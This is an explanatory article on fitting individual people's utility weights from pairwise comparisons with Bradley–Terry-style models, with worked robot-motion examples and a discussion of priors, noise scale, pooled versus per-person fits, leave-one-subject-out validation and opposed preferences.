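# Inferring individual people's utility functions from pairwise comparisons, and the limits of a single fitted objective

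## How choices between two options become weights

Preference learning from pairwise comparisons uses statistical methods to estimate what a person values from a series of choices between two options. The person might compare two robot motions, two patients waiting for a kidney, or two chatbot replies, and pick the better one. A statistical model turns these choices into a utility function, a rule that gives every option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. Most people find it far easier to say which of two things is better than to give each a calibrated score (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*), and this explains much of the method's appeal. The standard model, Bradley–Terry, is used in psychology, voting, sports ranking and the training of language models (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent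 advances in the Bradley–Terry model*).

The fitted function is usually put to use. An engineer gives it to a robot as the quantity to maximise, or the developer of a language model trains the model against it, in which case it is called a reward model. If one person answers the questions and only that person uses the machine, the worst outcome is a poor fit. With several people, one may want more of exactly what another wants less of, but the machine still has a single objective. What that objective can represent, whom it fails and how anyone would notice all depend on easily overlooked details of the fitting.

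### Features, weights and utility

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup across a table, past a vase. Two measured properties, called features, describe each motion: its speed, in units of 10 centimetres per second, and its clearance, the smallest distance between the arm and the vase, in units of 10 centimetres. A motion at 50 centimetres per second with a clearance of 20 centimetres has the features x = (5, 2). *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), a dissertation on robots that learn from comparisons, gives nearly the same pair as an example for driving: average speed and minimum distance to the closest car.

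A weight is the number that says how much, and in which direction, a feature changes a person's utility. With one weight per feature, the utility of a motion is

u(x) = w·x = w₁ × speed + w₂ × clearance.

For someone with weights w = (1, 3), the motion above has utility 5 + 6 = 11. The ratio of the two weights is an exchange rate, so this person would give up three steps of speed for one step of clearance. A negative weight on speed would mean that the person wants the arm to go slower. The weights also depend on the units. If we measure clearance in centimetres instead of steps of ten, the weight of 3 becomes 0.3, even though the person's preferences haven't changed.

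Control engineers usually work with a cost function, which is a utility function with the sign reversed. In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) fit a cost function to pairs of trajectories so that the preferred trajectory in each pair gets the lower cost. They then give this function to a controller that repeatedly plans the lowest-cost motion it can find.

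A weighted sum is a strong simplification. If the weight on speed is positive, faster is always better, so no speed in the middle of the range can be the favourite. Bıyık encountered this problem with a robot that played a kind of mini-golf. Users gave eight targets different scores, but the best shot under any linear utility lay near a corner of the area the robot could reach, so the linear method kept generating questions about the edges. After 15 questions, a Gaussian process (a flexible surface over the features, with no fixed weights) predicted the users' choices significantly better. Adding the square of speed as a third feature is a simpler fix that often works as well. It lets the utility rise to a peak and fall again while remaining a weighted sum.

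### From answers to weights

A choice between two motions carries information only about how they differ. So for each answer, subtract the features of the rejected motion from those of the chosen one and call the result d. The utility difference between the two is then w·d. A perfectly consistent person would always pick the motion with the higher utility, and w·d would never be negative. Real people waver and slip, so the method needs a choice model, an assumed link between the utility difference and the probability of the choice. The usual one is

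p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·d)).

If two motions have equal utility, the person is equally likely to pick either. If their utilities differ by 1, the person picks the better motion 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88% of the time.

To fit the weights, one looks for the w under which the person's actual answers are most probable. If the answers are independent of each other once the weights are given, their joint probability (the likelihood) is the product of the separate p's. Its logarithm is easier to handle:

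L(w) = Σ log p = −Σ log(1 + exp(−w·d)).

Differentiate one term and the result is exp(−w·d) / (1 + exp(−w·d)) times d. The fraction is just 1 − p. The gradient of L, the direction in which the fit improves fastest, is therefore

Σ (1 − p) d.

Each answer moves the weights in the direction of its difference vector, in proportion to the probability that the current weights gave to the opposite answer. An answer that the weights already predict at 99% hardly moves them. L is concave, so the climb cannot get stuck on a lower peak. This method is logistic regression on the differences, a connection that Fang and colleagues also make.

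Suppose the robot now has three possible motions: A = (5, 2), B = (4, 2) and C = (4, 3). A person compares every pair and picks A over B, C over B, and C over A. The three difference vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). In the third answer, the person accepts a slower motion to get more clearance.

The fit starts at w = (0, 0), which represents complete indifference. Every p is 0.5, so the gradient is 0.5 × [(1, 0) + (0, 1) + (−1, 1)] = (0, 1). A step of size 1 brings the weights to (0, 1). The speed weight is still 0 because the contributions from the first and third answers cancel.

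At w = (0, 1) the three utility differences are 0, 1 and 1, and the p's are 0.50, 0.73 and 0.73. The first answer now pushes with force 0.50 and the other two with 0.27 each. The gradient is (0.50 − 0.27, 0.27 + 0.27), or about (0.23, 0.54), and the second step ends at about (0.23, 1.54). The speed weight has become positive because the previous weights fit the first answer worst.

| Answer | d | p at (0, 0) | p at (0, 1) | p at (0.23, 1.54) | p at (1, 3) |
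|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| C over B | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| C over A | (−1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| All three together | | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.61 |

### Why the fit needs a prior

The climb continues without end in the direction shown in the table's last column. The weights (1, 3) give utility differences of 1, 3 and 2, all positive, so they predict all three answers. Doubling the weights doubles every difference, which raises every p and therefore the likelihood. At (10, 30) the joint probability of the three answers is 0.99995. There is always a larger pair that fits slightly better, so no finite pair is best.

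In 1957, Lester Ford worked out exactly when this happens in the older version of the model, which gives each object a single score and has no features. As Fang and colleagues describe his result, a finite best fit exists only if, for every way of splitting the objects into two groups, some object in each group has beaten some object in the other. Motion C has beaten both other motions and lost to neither, so its score grows without limit.

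This also happens with larger datasets. Krupa and colleagues trained on answers from a simulated judge who never made a mistake, and in four of their five fits, including the one on 1,000 comparisons, the fitted cost function ranked every training pair correctly. The problem gets worse as people answer more consistently, and a careful person who answers twenty questions about four features may well give answers that can be fitted perfectly too.

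The remedy is to charge for large weights. Instead of L(w) alone, maximise

L(w) − (λ/2) ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the price. A Bayesian reaches the same formula from a prior, a distribution over weights held before any answers come in: here a normal distribution centred on zero with variance 1/λ. With λ = 1 the three answers about the cup give weights of about (0.11, 0.69). With λ = 0.1 they give about (0.97, 2.51).

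The weights in the two fits differ in ratio as well as size. Clearance counts about six times as much as speed in the first fit and about two and a half times as much in the second. The three answers established only that both weights are positive and that clearance has the larger one; the penalty determined the ratio. The penalty has less effect as answers accumulate, but weights based on a few dozen answers per person mean little unless the analyst also reports λ.

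It also helps to track more than the single best w. Bıyık's robots keep a probability distribution over weights. After each answer, they multiply the probability of each candidate w by the probability of that answer under that w. The spread of the distribution shows which weights are still uncertain, and a robot can choose its next question to reduce that uncertainty.

### Logistic or normal noise

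The Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed an older alternative to the logistic curve in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He supposed that the quality an observer sees in an item, such as a handwriting specimen, varies from one look to the next along a normal distribution, and that the observer picks whichever item seems better at that moment. Frederick Mosteller developed the statistics in 1951, and the result is called the Thurstone–Mosteller model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry set out the logistic version in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had introduced it in 1929. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) describes both models as ranking items by giving each a one-dimensional rating; weights on features are an extension. For most purposes the choice between the models hardly matters, since after a rescaling by about 1.7 the two curves never differ by more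 than about one percentage point. They do treat slips differently, because a single answer that contradicts the weights can push a logistic fit with a force of at most 1 times d, whereas under normal noise the force keeps growing with the size of the surprise.

Both curves assume that a utility function exists. If a person picks A over B 73% of the time and C over A 88% of the time, both models require C to beat B at least 88% of the time. Circular preferences, as in rock–paper–scissors, fit neither model. According to the lecture notes *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, from the RLHF Book, a text on training language models with human feedback, people's preferences in that setting drift during labelling, shift with the framing of the question, and have several dimensions that the score reduces to one.

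### What the answers fix and what they leave open

The choice model uses only differences in utility, so adding the same constant to every option's utility changes no prediction, as the econometrician Heiss notes. The first motion's utility of 11 is meaningful only when compared with another motion's utility.

With enough answers to varied questions, the data fix the sign of each weight and the ratios between weights. Suppose instead that every question trades speed against distance from the vase in equal amounts, so that every difference d is a multiple of (1, −1). Then w·d depends only on w₁ − w₂, and the weights (1, 3) and (−2, 0) predict identical behaviour. Someone with the first set likes speed and someone with the second dislikes it, but no number of such questions can tell them apart, so whatever sign the fit gives the speed weight comes from the prior.

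More choices of the same kind can't determine the size of a person's weights, because the fitted size also depends on how noisily the person answers. Suppose Ana chooses 100 times between motions A and B, which differ by one step of speed. If she picks the faster motion 73 times, her weight on speed is log(73/27), or about 1. Ben picks it 88 times, which gives a weight of about 2. Ben may care twice as much about speed, or he may care exactly as much as Ana and answer with half the noise because he was paying more attention.

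To see why the answers cannot settle this, write a person's consistency as a factor β, so that

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·d)).

Roboticists call β the rationality coefficient, and economists call it the scale parameter. β and w appear only as a product, so doubling one and halving the other leaves every probability unchanged. Bierlaire, in *Choice with multiple alternatives*, explains that analysts therefore set β to 1 by convention, but warns that it still exists. Thurstone made the scale explicit from the start by using the spread of a person's fluctuating impressions as his unit of measurement. The choice of noise curve also changes the weights. The textbook chapter *Discrete Choice and Limited Dependent Variables* gives the conventional variances as 1 for normal noise and π²/3 for logistic noise, so the logistic weights for the same person come out roughly 1.8 times as large.

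β also moves with the questionnaire. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), a study of simulated driving with seven features, includes a pilot with a few users in which its researchers first estimated what each user wanted and then how consistently the answers followed from it. The average β was 1.6 when the users only compared two trajectories. It was 5.65 when they also had to say which feature had decided the matter. An analyst who fixed β at 1 in both conditions would report weights about three and a half times as large in the second, for people whose wants had not changed. The pilot was small, and the second set of questions also used pairs that differed in fewer features, which may have made them easier. That second possibility only reinforces the point, because an easier question is just another way to get larger weights.

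When the weights of different people are added up, the total depends on how noisy each person's answers are, which the answers alone don't determine. Suppose Ana's speed weight is still +1, and Cleo, who picks the slower motion 88 times in 100, has a weight of −2 if her answers are as noisy as Ana's. The sum is −1, so a robot that maximises total utility slows down. If Cleo's answers are half as noisy as Ana's, her corrected weight is −1 and the sum is 0. If they are a third as noisy, her corrected weight is about −0.67, the sum is positive, and the robot speeds up.

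Comparing the size of weights or utilities between people requires an extra assumption. Setting β to 1 for everyone implicitly assumes that their choices are equally noisy. Other conventions are to scale each person's weights so that the vector has length 1, to rescale utilities so that each person's worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, or to assume that some feature, such as money, is worth the same to everyone. Which option has the highest total utility can depend on the convention used. Fitting cannot show which convention is right, because each is partly a judgment about how much one person's wants should count against another's.

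This problem does not affect the sign of a weight. Noise makes a weight smaller or larger but cannot turn a positive one negative, as long as the person picks the better option more often than the worse. So we can say that Ana and Cleo have opposed weights, meaning weights with different signs on the same feature, without assuming anything about size.

### One set of weights, or one for each person

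An individual fit estimates one person's weights from that person's answers alone. It comes closest to what Thurstone had in mind. He wrote in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* that his law applies ideally to a single observer who makes several hundred judgments of each possible pair. Nobody outside a laboratory will make that many judgments. With ten features and thirty answers, the prior determines much of an individual fit.

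A pooled fit combines everybody's answers to find one w for all of them. If people share their weights and their noise, it is the better estimate because it uses more data. If they don't, it still returns a w, but that w is not the average of the individual weights. If one person's speed weight is 1 and another's is 5, and both answer the A-or-B question equally often, they pick the faster motion 73% and 99% of the time. Together they pick it 86% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of about 1.8, while the average of their weights is 3. The likelihood also adds up answers, so someone who gives 200 of them counts ten times as much as someone who gives 20.

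Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no Bradley–Terry model could have produced the data, maximum likelihood returns the Bradley–Terry model whose choice probabilities are closest to the real ones. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of distance between distributions, with each pair counting in proportion to how often it appears in the data. The pooled weights of a mixed group therefore depend on which questions the organisers asked. If they ask more about fast motions, the weights can shift even though nobody's preferences have changed.

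Thurstone thought his method could safely be extended from one observer to a group unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Opposed weights split a group in this way, and if the organiser has discarded the record of who gave which answer, the split may be impossible to recover. Fang and colleagues review the mathematics of mixtures, in which several hidden groups each have their own scores. In general the comparisons do not determine these scores, but for two groups they almost always do, provided there are at least five objects and the data cover every pair. Keeping a name or an identifying number with each answer avoids this problem.

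Partial pooling lies between the two. It gives each person i their own weights wᵢ but treats these as draws from a normal distribution around a group average m, with spread τ, and maximises

Σᵢ [ Lᵢ(wᵢ) − ‖wᵢ − m‖² / (2τ²) ],

where Lᵢ is the log-likelihood of person i's answers. This is the earlier penalty with one change: it pulls each person towards the group instead of towards zero. The answers of the whole group supply m and τ. If τ is tiny everyone gets the pooled weights, and if it is huge everyone gets an individual fit. A separate τ for each feature is often sensible, because people may agree about one thing and not another. In one of Bıyık's driving studies the users' weights varied widely on keeping to the centre of the lane and on distance from the edge of the road, but were very similar on speed and on avoiding collisions.

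The pull toward the group average is strongest for people who have answered few questions, and it does the most harm to those whose tastes oppose the group's. Suppose the group's average weight on speed is +1, with τ = 1. A new user compares a faster with a slower motion four times, one step of speed apart, and picks the faster one once. An individual fit without a penalty gives a weight of −1.1. Partial pooling gives exactly 0, so the robot treats the user as indifferent to speed. In a group that agrees more closely, with τ = 0.5, the same four answers give +0.6, and the robot speeds up for someone who chose the slower motion three times out of four. Correcting this takes more answers. With forty answers in the same proportion and τ back at 1, the weight is −0.86. The same pull would have helped a user who shared the group's taste but chose the slower motion by mistake, and distinguishing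 the two cases requires further answers that are kept out of the fit.

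## Testing the weights on unseen answers and unseen people

Reproducing the answers used to fit the weights proves little, as the three answers about the cup showed. Analysts usually set some answers aside before fitting, then check how well the weights predict them. They can set aside a few answers from every person or all the answers from a few people. When people want opposite things, these two tests can give very different scores on the same data.

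The held-out test keeps every person in the fit but leaves out some of their answers. Suppose Ana has answered 60 questions. The analyst sets aside 20 at random and fits Ana's weights to the other 40. For each of the 20, the model predicts that Ana chose the motion with the higher utility, and the analyst checks the prediction against her real answer. The share of correct predictions estimates how often the model will be right about Ana's next answer. The prior's λ must also be chosen using only the 40 answers, because picking the value that scores best on the 20 would make them part of the fit. If Ana's wants may drift, the 20 should be her latest answers instead of a random draw, since in use the model will have to predict later answers from earlier ones.

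The leave-one-subject-out test removes one person at a time. It first removes all of Ana's answers, fits a single set of weights to everyone else's, and scores how well those weights predict hers. It then puts Ana's answers back, removes Ben's, and repeats the process for each person, so six people need six fits and get six scores. Each score estimates how well the model predicts a stranger's answers, such as those of someone who walks up to the robot without having answered any questions.

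Tests on unseen answers and tests on unseen people measure different things, and neither is a stricter version of the other. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise analysts to decide first what will be new when the model is in use, whether a record, a person or a clinic, and to hold out exactly that. Analysts of large surveys usually hold out many people at once. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) fitted its models to 85% of the participants, tested them on the remaining 15%, and repeated this with 20 different splits. In two of its tasks, each of 1,151 people had made only five comparisons, too few for individual fits to be of much use. *PerSPL* (2026), a study of personalised language models, used a test between the two designs, in which each new user gives 12 comparisons and the model then predicts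 others. A real product could do something similar with a newcomer.

### When the same person is on both sides of the split

Many analysts pool everyone's answers and hold out a random tenth for testing. Almost everyone then has answers in both the training and test sets, so the test score is weak evidence of how well the weights predict the answers of new people.

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the danger with an invented example in which an algorithm must detect Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person contributes ten recordings. If the analyst splits the data by recording, the algorithm has already seen nine recordings of a healthy person at exactly 0.4 metres per second, so it labels the tenth one healthy.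 It gets everything right only because it recognises the four people. If the analyst splits the data by person, the algorithm is right about half the time.

They then tried both splits on real data from 30 people who carried a phone during activities such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. An algorithm classified the activity. Splitting by record gave an error of 2%, whether the data came from two people or thirty. Splitting by person gave 27% with two people and 9% with thirty, falling to about 7% when each fit used nearly all thirty. In simulated data, where the true error was known, splitting by person gave a much closer estimate of it than splitting by record.

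Of 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors for clinical predictions, 28 made this mistake and split their data by record. Their median error was 5.6%, against 13% for the papers that split by person. The two groups worked on different problems, so the split may not explain the whole gap. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, a more recent study of brain recordings, shows that recognising people can be enough to predict their diagnoses. It trained a classifier only to recognise people, with no access to diagnoses. Looking up the diagnosis of whichever person the classifier named then separated depressed from healthy participants perfectly.

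*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) sets out two reviewers' reservations about the 2017 paper, together with a reply. Max Little objected that people often differ so much that the person left out doesn't resemble the people in the fit. The score is then too low, and with few people it also varies widely. Little advised running both tests and looking for the cause of any gap. The original team replied that a doctor who diagnoses new patients faces the same mismatch. I think the reply is right for preferences, because an analyst should worry about strangers whose tastes are missing from the training group.

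Shuffling the rows is less of a problem for a plain pooled fit, because weights on speed and clearance contain nothing that identifies a person. It is a bigger problem when the model stores separate weights for each person or receives a user profile. For example, a partially pooled model predicts a known user's answers from that user's own weights and a stranger's answers from the group average. It therefore has two accuracies, and a developer who reports only the one for known users is making the mistake that Saeb and colleagues describe.

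### Six users and one speed weight

Suppose six people compare pairs of robot motions that differ by one unit in either speed or clearance, but not both. All six have a clearance weight of +2. Four have a speed weight of +2, and the other two have −2. Each person answers enough questions that we can ignore sampling error in the fits.

With weights of this size, the four people who want the robot to speed up pick the faster motion on 88% of the speed questions, and the two who want it to slow down pick it on 12%. Together, the six pick the faster motion 63% of the time, which gives a pooled speed weight of log(0.627/0.373), or 0.52. The mean of their six speed weights is 0.67. Both are positive, so a robot that maximises either will speed up for everyone, including the two who want it to slow down.

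Fitting each user separately gives the speed weight the right sign for every user and predicts 88% of the held-out speed answers. The other 12% reflect the users' inconsistency, which no model can predict. In the leave-one-subject-out test, the speed weight is positive whichever user is left out, so the model always predicts a preference for the faster motion. The weight is 0.31 without one of the four users who prefer faster motion and 0.99 without one of the two who prefer slower motion. The model correctly predicts about 88% of the speed answers from the four and 12% of those from the two, for an average of 63% across all six users.

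| | Speed weight fitted to the other five | Speed answers, individual fit | Speed answers, leave-one-subject-out | Speed and clearance mixed, leave-one-subject-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Four like speed, two dislike it** | | | | |
| Each of the four | +0.31 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Each of the two | +0.99 | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| Average | | 88% | 63% | 75% |
| **Three like speed, three dislike it** | | | | |
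| Each who likes it | −0.31 | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| Each who dislikes it | +0.31 | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| Average | | 88% | 12% | 50% |

No shared model can exceed 63%, even a neural network trained on a million answers from the same six people. Without information about who is answering, the best a model can do is predict the more popular answer, and only 63% of the answers match it. Using that information accounts for the 25-point gap between 63% and 88%.

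In practice, the score would probably cover all the questions together. Everyone agrees about clearance, so the model predicts 88% of clearance answers correctly for strangers too. If half the questions are about clearance, the overall score is 75%. The model is as accurate as possible for four users and no better than chance for the other two, whose clearance answers it gets right and whose speed answers it gets backwards. The overall score alone would suggest a decent model that is sometimes wrong about everybody.

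This kind of agreement also raises language models' scores. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test built from individual users' stated needs, reward models with no information about the user still picked the preferred answer 70–75% of the time. The paper attributes this to overlap between what individual users want and what makes answers good in general, such as a clear structure. A model that received the users' actual criteria scored 98–99%.

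### What happens when the group splits evenly

If three users like speed and three dislike it, the pooled speed weight is exactly 0, just as it would be if all six were indifferent to speed. When each user is left out of the fit in turn, the model scores 12% on that user's answers, well below the 50% one might expect with no information about speed.

This happens because removing any one person leaves five people, most of whom have the opposite preference. Without one of the people who like speed, two of the remaining five like it and three don't, and the fitted weight is −0.31. The model then predicts the slower motion for someone who wants the faster one. Removing someone who dislikes speed produces the opposite error.

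Kohavi (1995), in *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection*, gives the extreme case. If half the labels in a dataset are yes and half are no, and the model predicts the more common label in its training data, leaving out one item at a time gives an accuracy of 0%. Austin, Pe’er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, proved that the effect is general. Taking out one case always moves the average of the rest in the opposite direction, so the average training label and the label of the missing case have a correlation of exactly −1. When they ran logistic regression on random numbers, the average score was 0.23, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the cases and a fair test on random numbers gives 0.5.

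Their remedy is to drop a second case with the opposite label from each fit. In the robot example, whenever we leave out someone who likes speed, we also drop someone who dislikes it. With the 3:3 group, two of each remain, so the fitted weight is 0 and everybody scores 50%, as they should when the model has no information about a stranger's preference. With the 4:2 group, three who like speed and one who doesn't remain, and the scores stay at 88% and 12%. So the failure for the two users is real, but the 12% in the evenly split group is an artifact of the test. To apply the remedy, an analyst first needs to fit each person separately to learn which side they are on.

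Looking at predicted probabilities instead of counting correct predictions also helps. A speed weight of −0.31 gives the faster motion a 42% probability of being chosen, which is only a slight preference for the slower one. Counting right and wrong predictions scores that 42% the same as 1%.

### Scores for each person, with intervals

These are reasons to publish one score per person and, where people might be opposed, one per feature. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with a constructed dataset of 30 people and 20 records each. Splitting by record gives an accuracy of 97%. Leaving out one person at a time gives 71%, but they note that this pooled score "describes no single subject", since the individual scores range from 50% to 95%.

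The average score also depends on whether it is taken over answers or over people. Suppose the four users who like speed answered 60 speed questions each and the other two answered 20 each. The leave-one-subject-out score is then 77% averaged over answers, but still 63% averaged over people. The first figure estimates accuracy on the next answer if the users who answered most continue to do so, and the second estimates accuracy on the next person. A report can give both if it labels them.

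Individual scores are noisy because they rest on few answers. If the model's true accuracy for a person is p and the test has n answers, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 7 percentage points for p = 0.88 and n = 20. With so few answers, an interval of two standard errors either side of the score can extend past 100%, so it is better to solve for the values of p that are compatible with the score, as Kohavi does. If the model predicts 18 of a person's 20 answers correctly, the 95% interval for p is 70% to 97%.

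Twenty speed answers are still enough to detect a user like the two in the example. Two correct predictions out of 20 give an interval of 3% to 30%, well below the 50% expected from a coin toss. Ten correct out of 20 on mixed questions give an interval of 30% to 70%, which fits many explanations, including a person who answers at random. This is another reason to test the features separately.

The precision of the group average depends mainly on the number of people. Six people with 20 speed answers each supply 120 answers, and treating these as independent gives the 63% a standard error of 4 points. Calculating the standard error from the spread between the six individual scores gives 16 points. A thousand more answers from the same six people would hardly change this second figure.

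### What opposed preferences rule out

Suppose Ana prefers motion x to motion y, and Cleo prefers y to x. A utility function that fits Ana's preference must rate x higher, and one that fits Cleo's must rate y higher, so no function of the motion alone can fit both. This is true of a neural network as much as a weighted sum, and more data won't change it. To fit both people, the function must depend on something besides the motion, such as who is using the robot or what they are doing at the time.

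If two people's weights on speed have opposite signs, they disagree about any two motions that differ only in speed. People can also disagree when their weights have the same signs. Suppose one person has weights (2, 1) on speed and clearance and another has (1, 2), so both like speed and clearance. If one motion is one unit faster than another and passes one unit closer to the vase, then d = (1, −1), and the utility difference is +1 for the first person and −1 for the second. Two people with linear utilities agree on every possible comparison only if one person's weights are a positive multiple of the other's. If the differences d point in all directions equally often, the share of questions on which they disagree is the angle between their weight vectors divided by 180 degrees. This is about 20% for (2, 1) and (1, 2), and 50% for (2, 2) and (−2, 2), the two kinds of user in the example.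 Checking for opposite signs therefore finds the starkest disagreements but misses many others.

A single outcome can still please two people whose weights conflict. Suppose one user has weights of (2, 2) on speed and clearance, another has (−2, 2), and the robot can make three motions, (5, 2), (4, 2) and (4, 4). The users disagree about which of the first two is better, but both rank the third first, because its extra clearance adds 4 to its utility and the difference in speed changes utility by at most 2. Whether one outcome can satisfy everybody depends on which options exist, and an engineer can sometimes add one. The robot could also recognise its user and choose a motion to suit that person, and then the users wouldn't need a common outcome.

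The group can still have a common objective. One could add up the six users' utilities after deciding how to scale them, protect whoever would be worst off, or let people vote. The pooled weights (0.52, 2) are also a group objective, and they have at least one attractive property. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, calls a method of learning rewards unanimous if the learned function prefers one response to another whenever every annotator does. The pooled weights meet this condition for the six users on every pair of motions, because the clearance weight is the same as everybody's and the speed weight lies between the two extremes.

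Choosing the objective is still hard. With three people and three options, majority voting can produce a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by two votes to one. No utility function can represent this cycle. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which learns a reward function for each annotator and then combines them with a voting rule, lets its users swap one rule for another, because impossibility theorems show that no rule has every desirable property. These are difficulties in deciding what the group should do, and the leave-one-subject-out score doesn't address them. It measures how well an objective predicts a new person's choices, and a fair compromise may predict nobody's choices particularly well.

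### What can look like opposed weights

An analyst should make sure that two groups with opposed tastes exist before designing anything around them, because a negative weight in an individual fit can have several other causes.

When a person's fitted weight has the wrong sign, the most common cause is probably too few answers. Suppose everyone in a group has a speed weight of +0.5 and so picks the faster motion 62% of the time. If each person answers ten speed questions, about 13% of the group will pick the slower motion more often than the faster one, and their individual fits will have the wrong sign. With a hundred questions each, that share falls below 1%.

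Rouder and Haaf (2021), in *Are There Reliable Qualitative Individual Difference in Cognition?*, developed a check for this problem in psychology experiments. They fit two models to everyone's data and compute how strongly the data favour one over the other. The first model allows each person's true effect to have either sign. The second requires all the true effects to be positive, though they may differ in size. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word more slowly when the word spells a different colour. Nine of the 121 people in one dataset seemed to show the reverse, but the data favoured the all-positive model by about 6 to 1. In an experiment on judging tilted patterns, where most of the 58 participants were quicker with patterns that leaned to the right, the data favoured the either-sign model by about 1,700 to 1.

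Real reversals can show up in this way even when they are rare. In *The truth revisited*, Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder (2020) studied the tendency to believe statements more after hearing them before. They analysed eight datasets with 1,105 people in all, and in five of the datasets they found a minority who reliably believed repeated statements less. Rouder and Haaf fully expect reversals in matters of taste. Their rule of thumb for detecting them is 100 trials per person in each condition, far more than most preference surveys collect. Schubert, Hagemann and Göttmann (2021), in *Do Individual Effects Reflect Quantitative or Qualitative Differences in Cognition?*, recommend simulating the planned study instead of relying on any fixed number. This is easy for pairwise comparisons, where a researcher can invent people with known weights, generate their answers, fit the model, and count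 how many fitted weights have the wrong sign.

A missing feature can also flip the sign of a fitted weight, and collecting more answers won't correct it. Suppose each unit of speed adds one unit of noise, and nobody has measured noise. A user with a weight of +1 on speed and −3 on noise will answer exactly like someone with a speed weight of −2. The fitted weight predicts this user's answers well as long as speed and noise rise together. Once an engineer installs a quieter motor, the robot will still move slowly, even though the user would now prefer it to move fast. Researchers can check for a missing feature by asking people why they chose as they did, measuring whatever they mention, and showing them pairs in which speed changes but the suspected feature doesn't.

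When two features nearly always move together, their weights are hard to tell apart, even if both features are measured. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) analyzes this problem for two features, such as truthfulness and following instructions, whose values are normally distributed across responses. An analyst can distinguish the two weights using pairs in which one response is better on one feature and worse on the other. Half of all pairs are like this if the features are uncorrelated, but only 14% are at a correlation of 0.9. At that correlation, a person who answers 30 questions sees about four such pairs, and one careless answer can change the weights substantially. The analyst can compute the correlation before asking any questions and choose pairs that reduce it. If the answers have already been collected, the analyst can refit the weights on random resamples of a person's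 answers to see whether each weight keeps its sign.

Finally, a person may like a middle value of a feature best. The psychologist Clyde Coombs built his unfolding model on this idea. All the options lie on a line, and everyone has a favourite point on it. As *Ranking patterns of the unfolding model and arrangements* defines it, a person prefers whichever option is closer to that point. If everyone's preferences have this form, majorities cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *As you like it* (2018), which locates people's favourite points from paired comparisons, cites evidence that models with favourite points describe behaviour better than some models in which more of a feature is always better or always worse.

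When someone likes a middle speed best, a linear fit still gives speed a single positive or negative weight, and the sign depends on the questions. Suppose Ana and Cleo both like a speed of 4 best. If Ana sees only motions between 1 and 4, and Cleo only motions between 4 and 7, Ana will get a positive speed weight and Cleo a negative one, though they want the same thing. If their favourites are 3 and 6 and both see motions between 3 and 6, the opposite signs are correct within that range and wrong outside it. Giving everyone the same questions over the full range keeps people with the same preferences from getting opposite signs. One way to find a peak is to sort the pairs by the speed halfway between their two motions and plot how often the person picks the faster one. If the person's preference has no peak, it has the same direction at every speed. If it has a peak, the person picks the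 faster motion in slow pairs and the slower motion in fast pairs, and the curve crosses 50% at the favourite speed. Adding the square of speed to the features is a numerical version of the same check, and held-out answers will show whether the extra feature improves the predictions.

### Refused loans and forty-one sets of weights

A 2025 study of counterfactual explanations tested individual weights on real people. These explanations tell someone what would have changed a computer's decision to reject them, for example that the bank would have approved their loan if their income had been $4,000 higher. Usually several different changes would have worked, and software picks the "closest" one. The standard measure of closeness divides the change in each feature by that feature's range, then adds up the results. This cost function gives every feature the same weight, so it treats a new degree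 as comparable to a smaller loan.

Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, first tried to improve on the standard measure with a single set of unequal weights, which they chose themselves. In a pilot, 20 people imagined 20 rejected loan applications and picked between two ways to get each one approved. One was closer by the standard measure and the other by the researchers' weights. Participants chose the option favoured by the researchers' weights in only 36% of cases. Because every pair set one measure against the other, the remaining 64% necessarily went to the standard measure's option, which is little evidence in favour of equal weights. The participants also disagreed with each other. One ranked improving a credit score as the second-easiest of five changes, and another ranked it as the hardest.

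For the main study, 41 people each made 25 comparisons in an interview. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers, with a normal prior centred on zero. In a second interview, each participant saw 15 new applications with two options each, one closer by the standard measure and the other closer by the participant's own weights. On average, participants chose the option closer by their own weights 80% of the time, and 31 of the 41 did so in at least 70% of cases. Two did so in only six of the 15 cases (40%). Bad luck doesn't explain a result that low, because someone who sided with their weights 80% of the time would have less than a one in a thousand chance of doing so six times or fewer. The fitted weights failed for those two people, which the average doesn't show.

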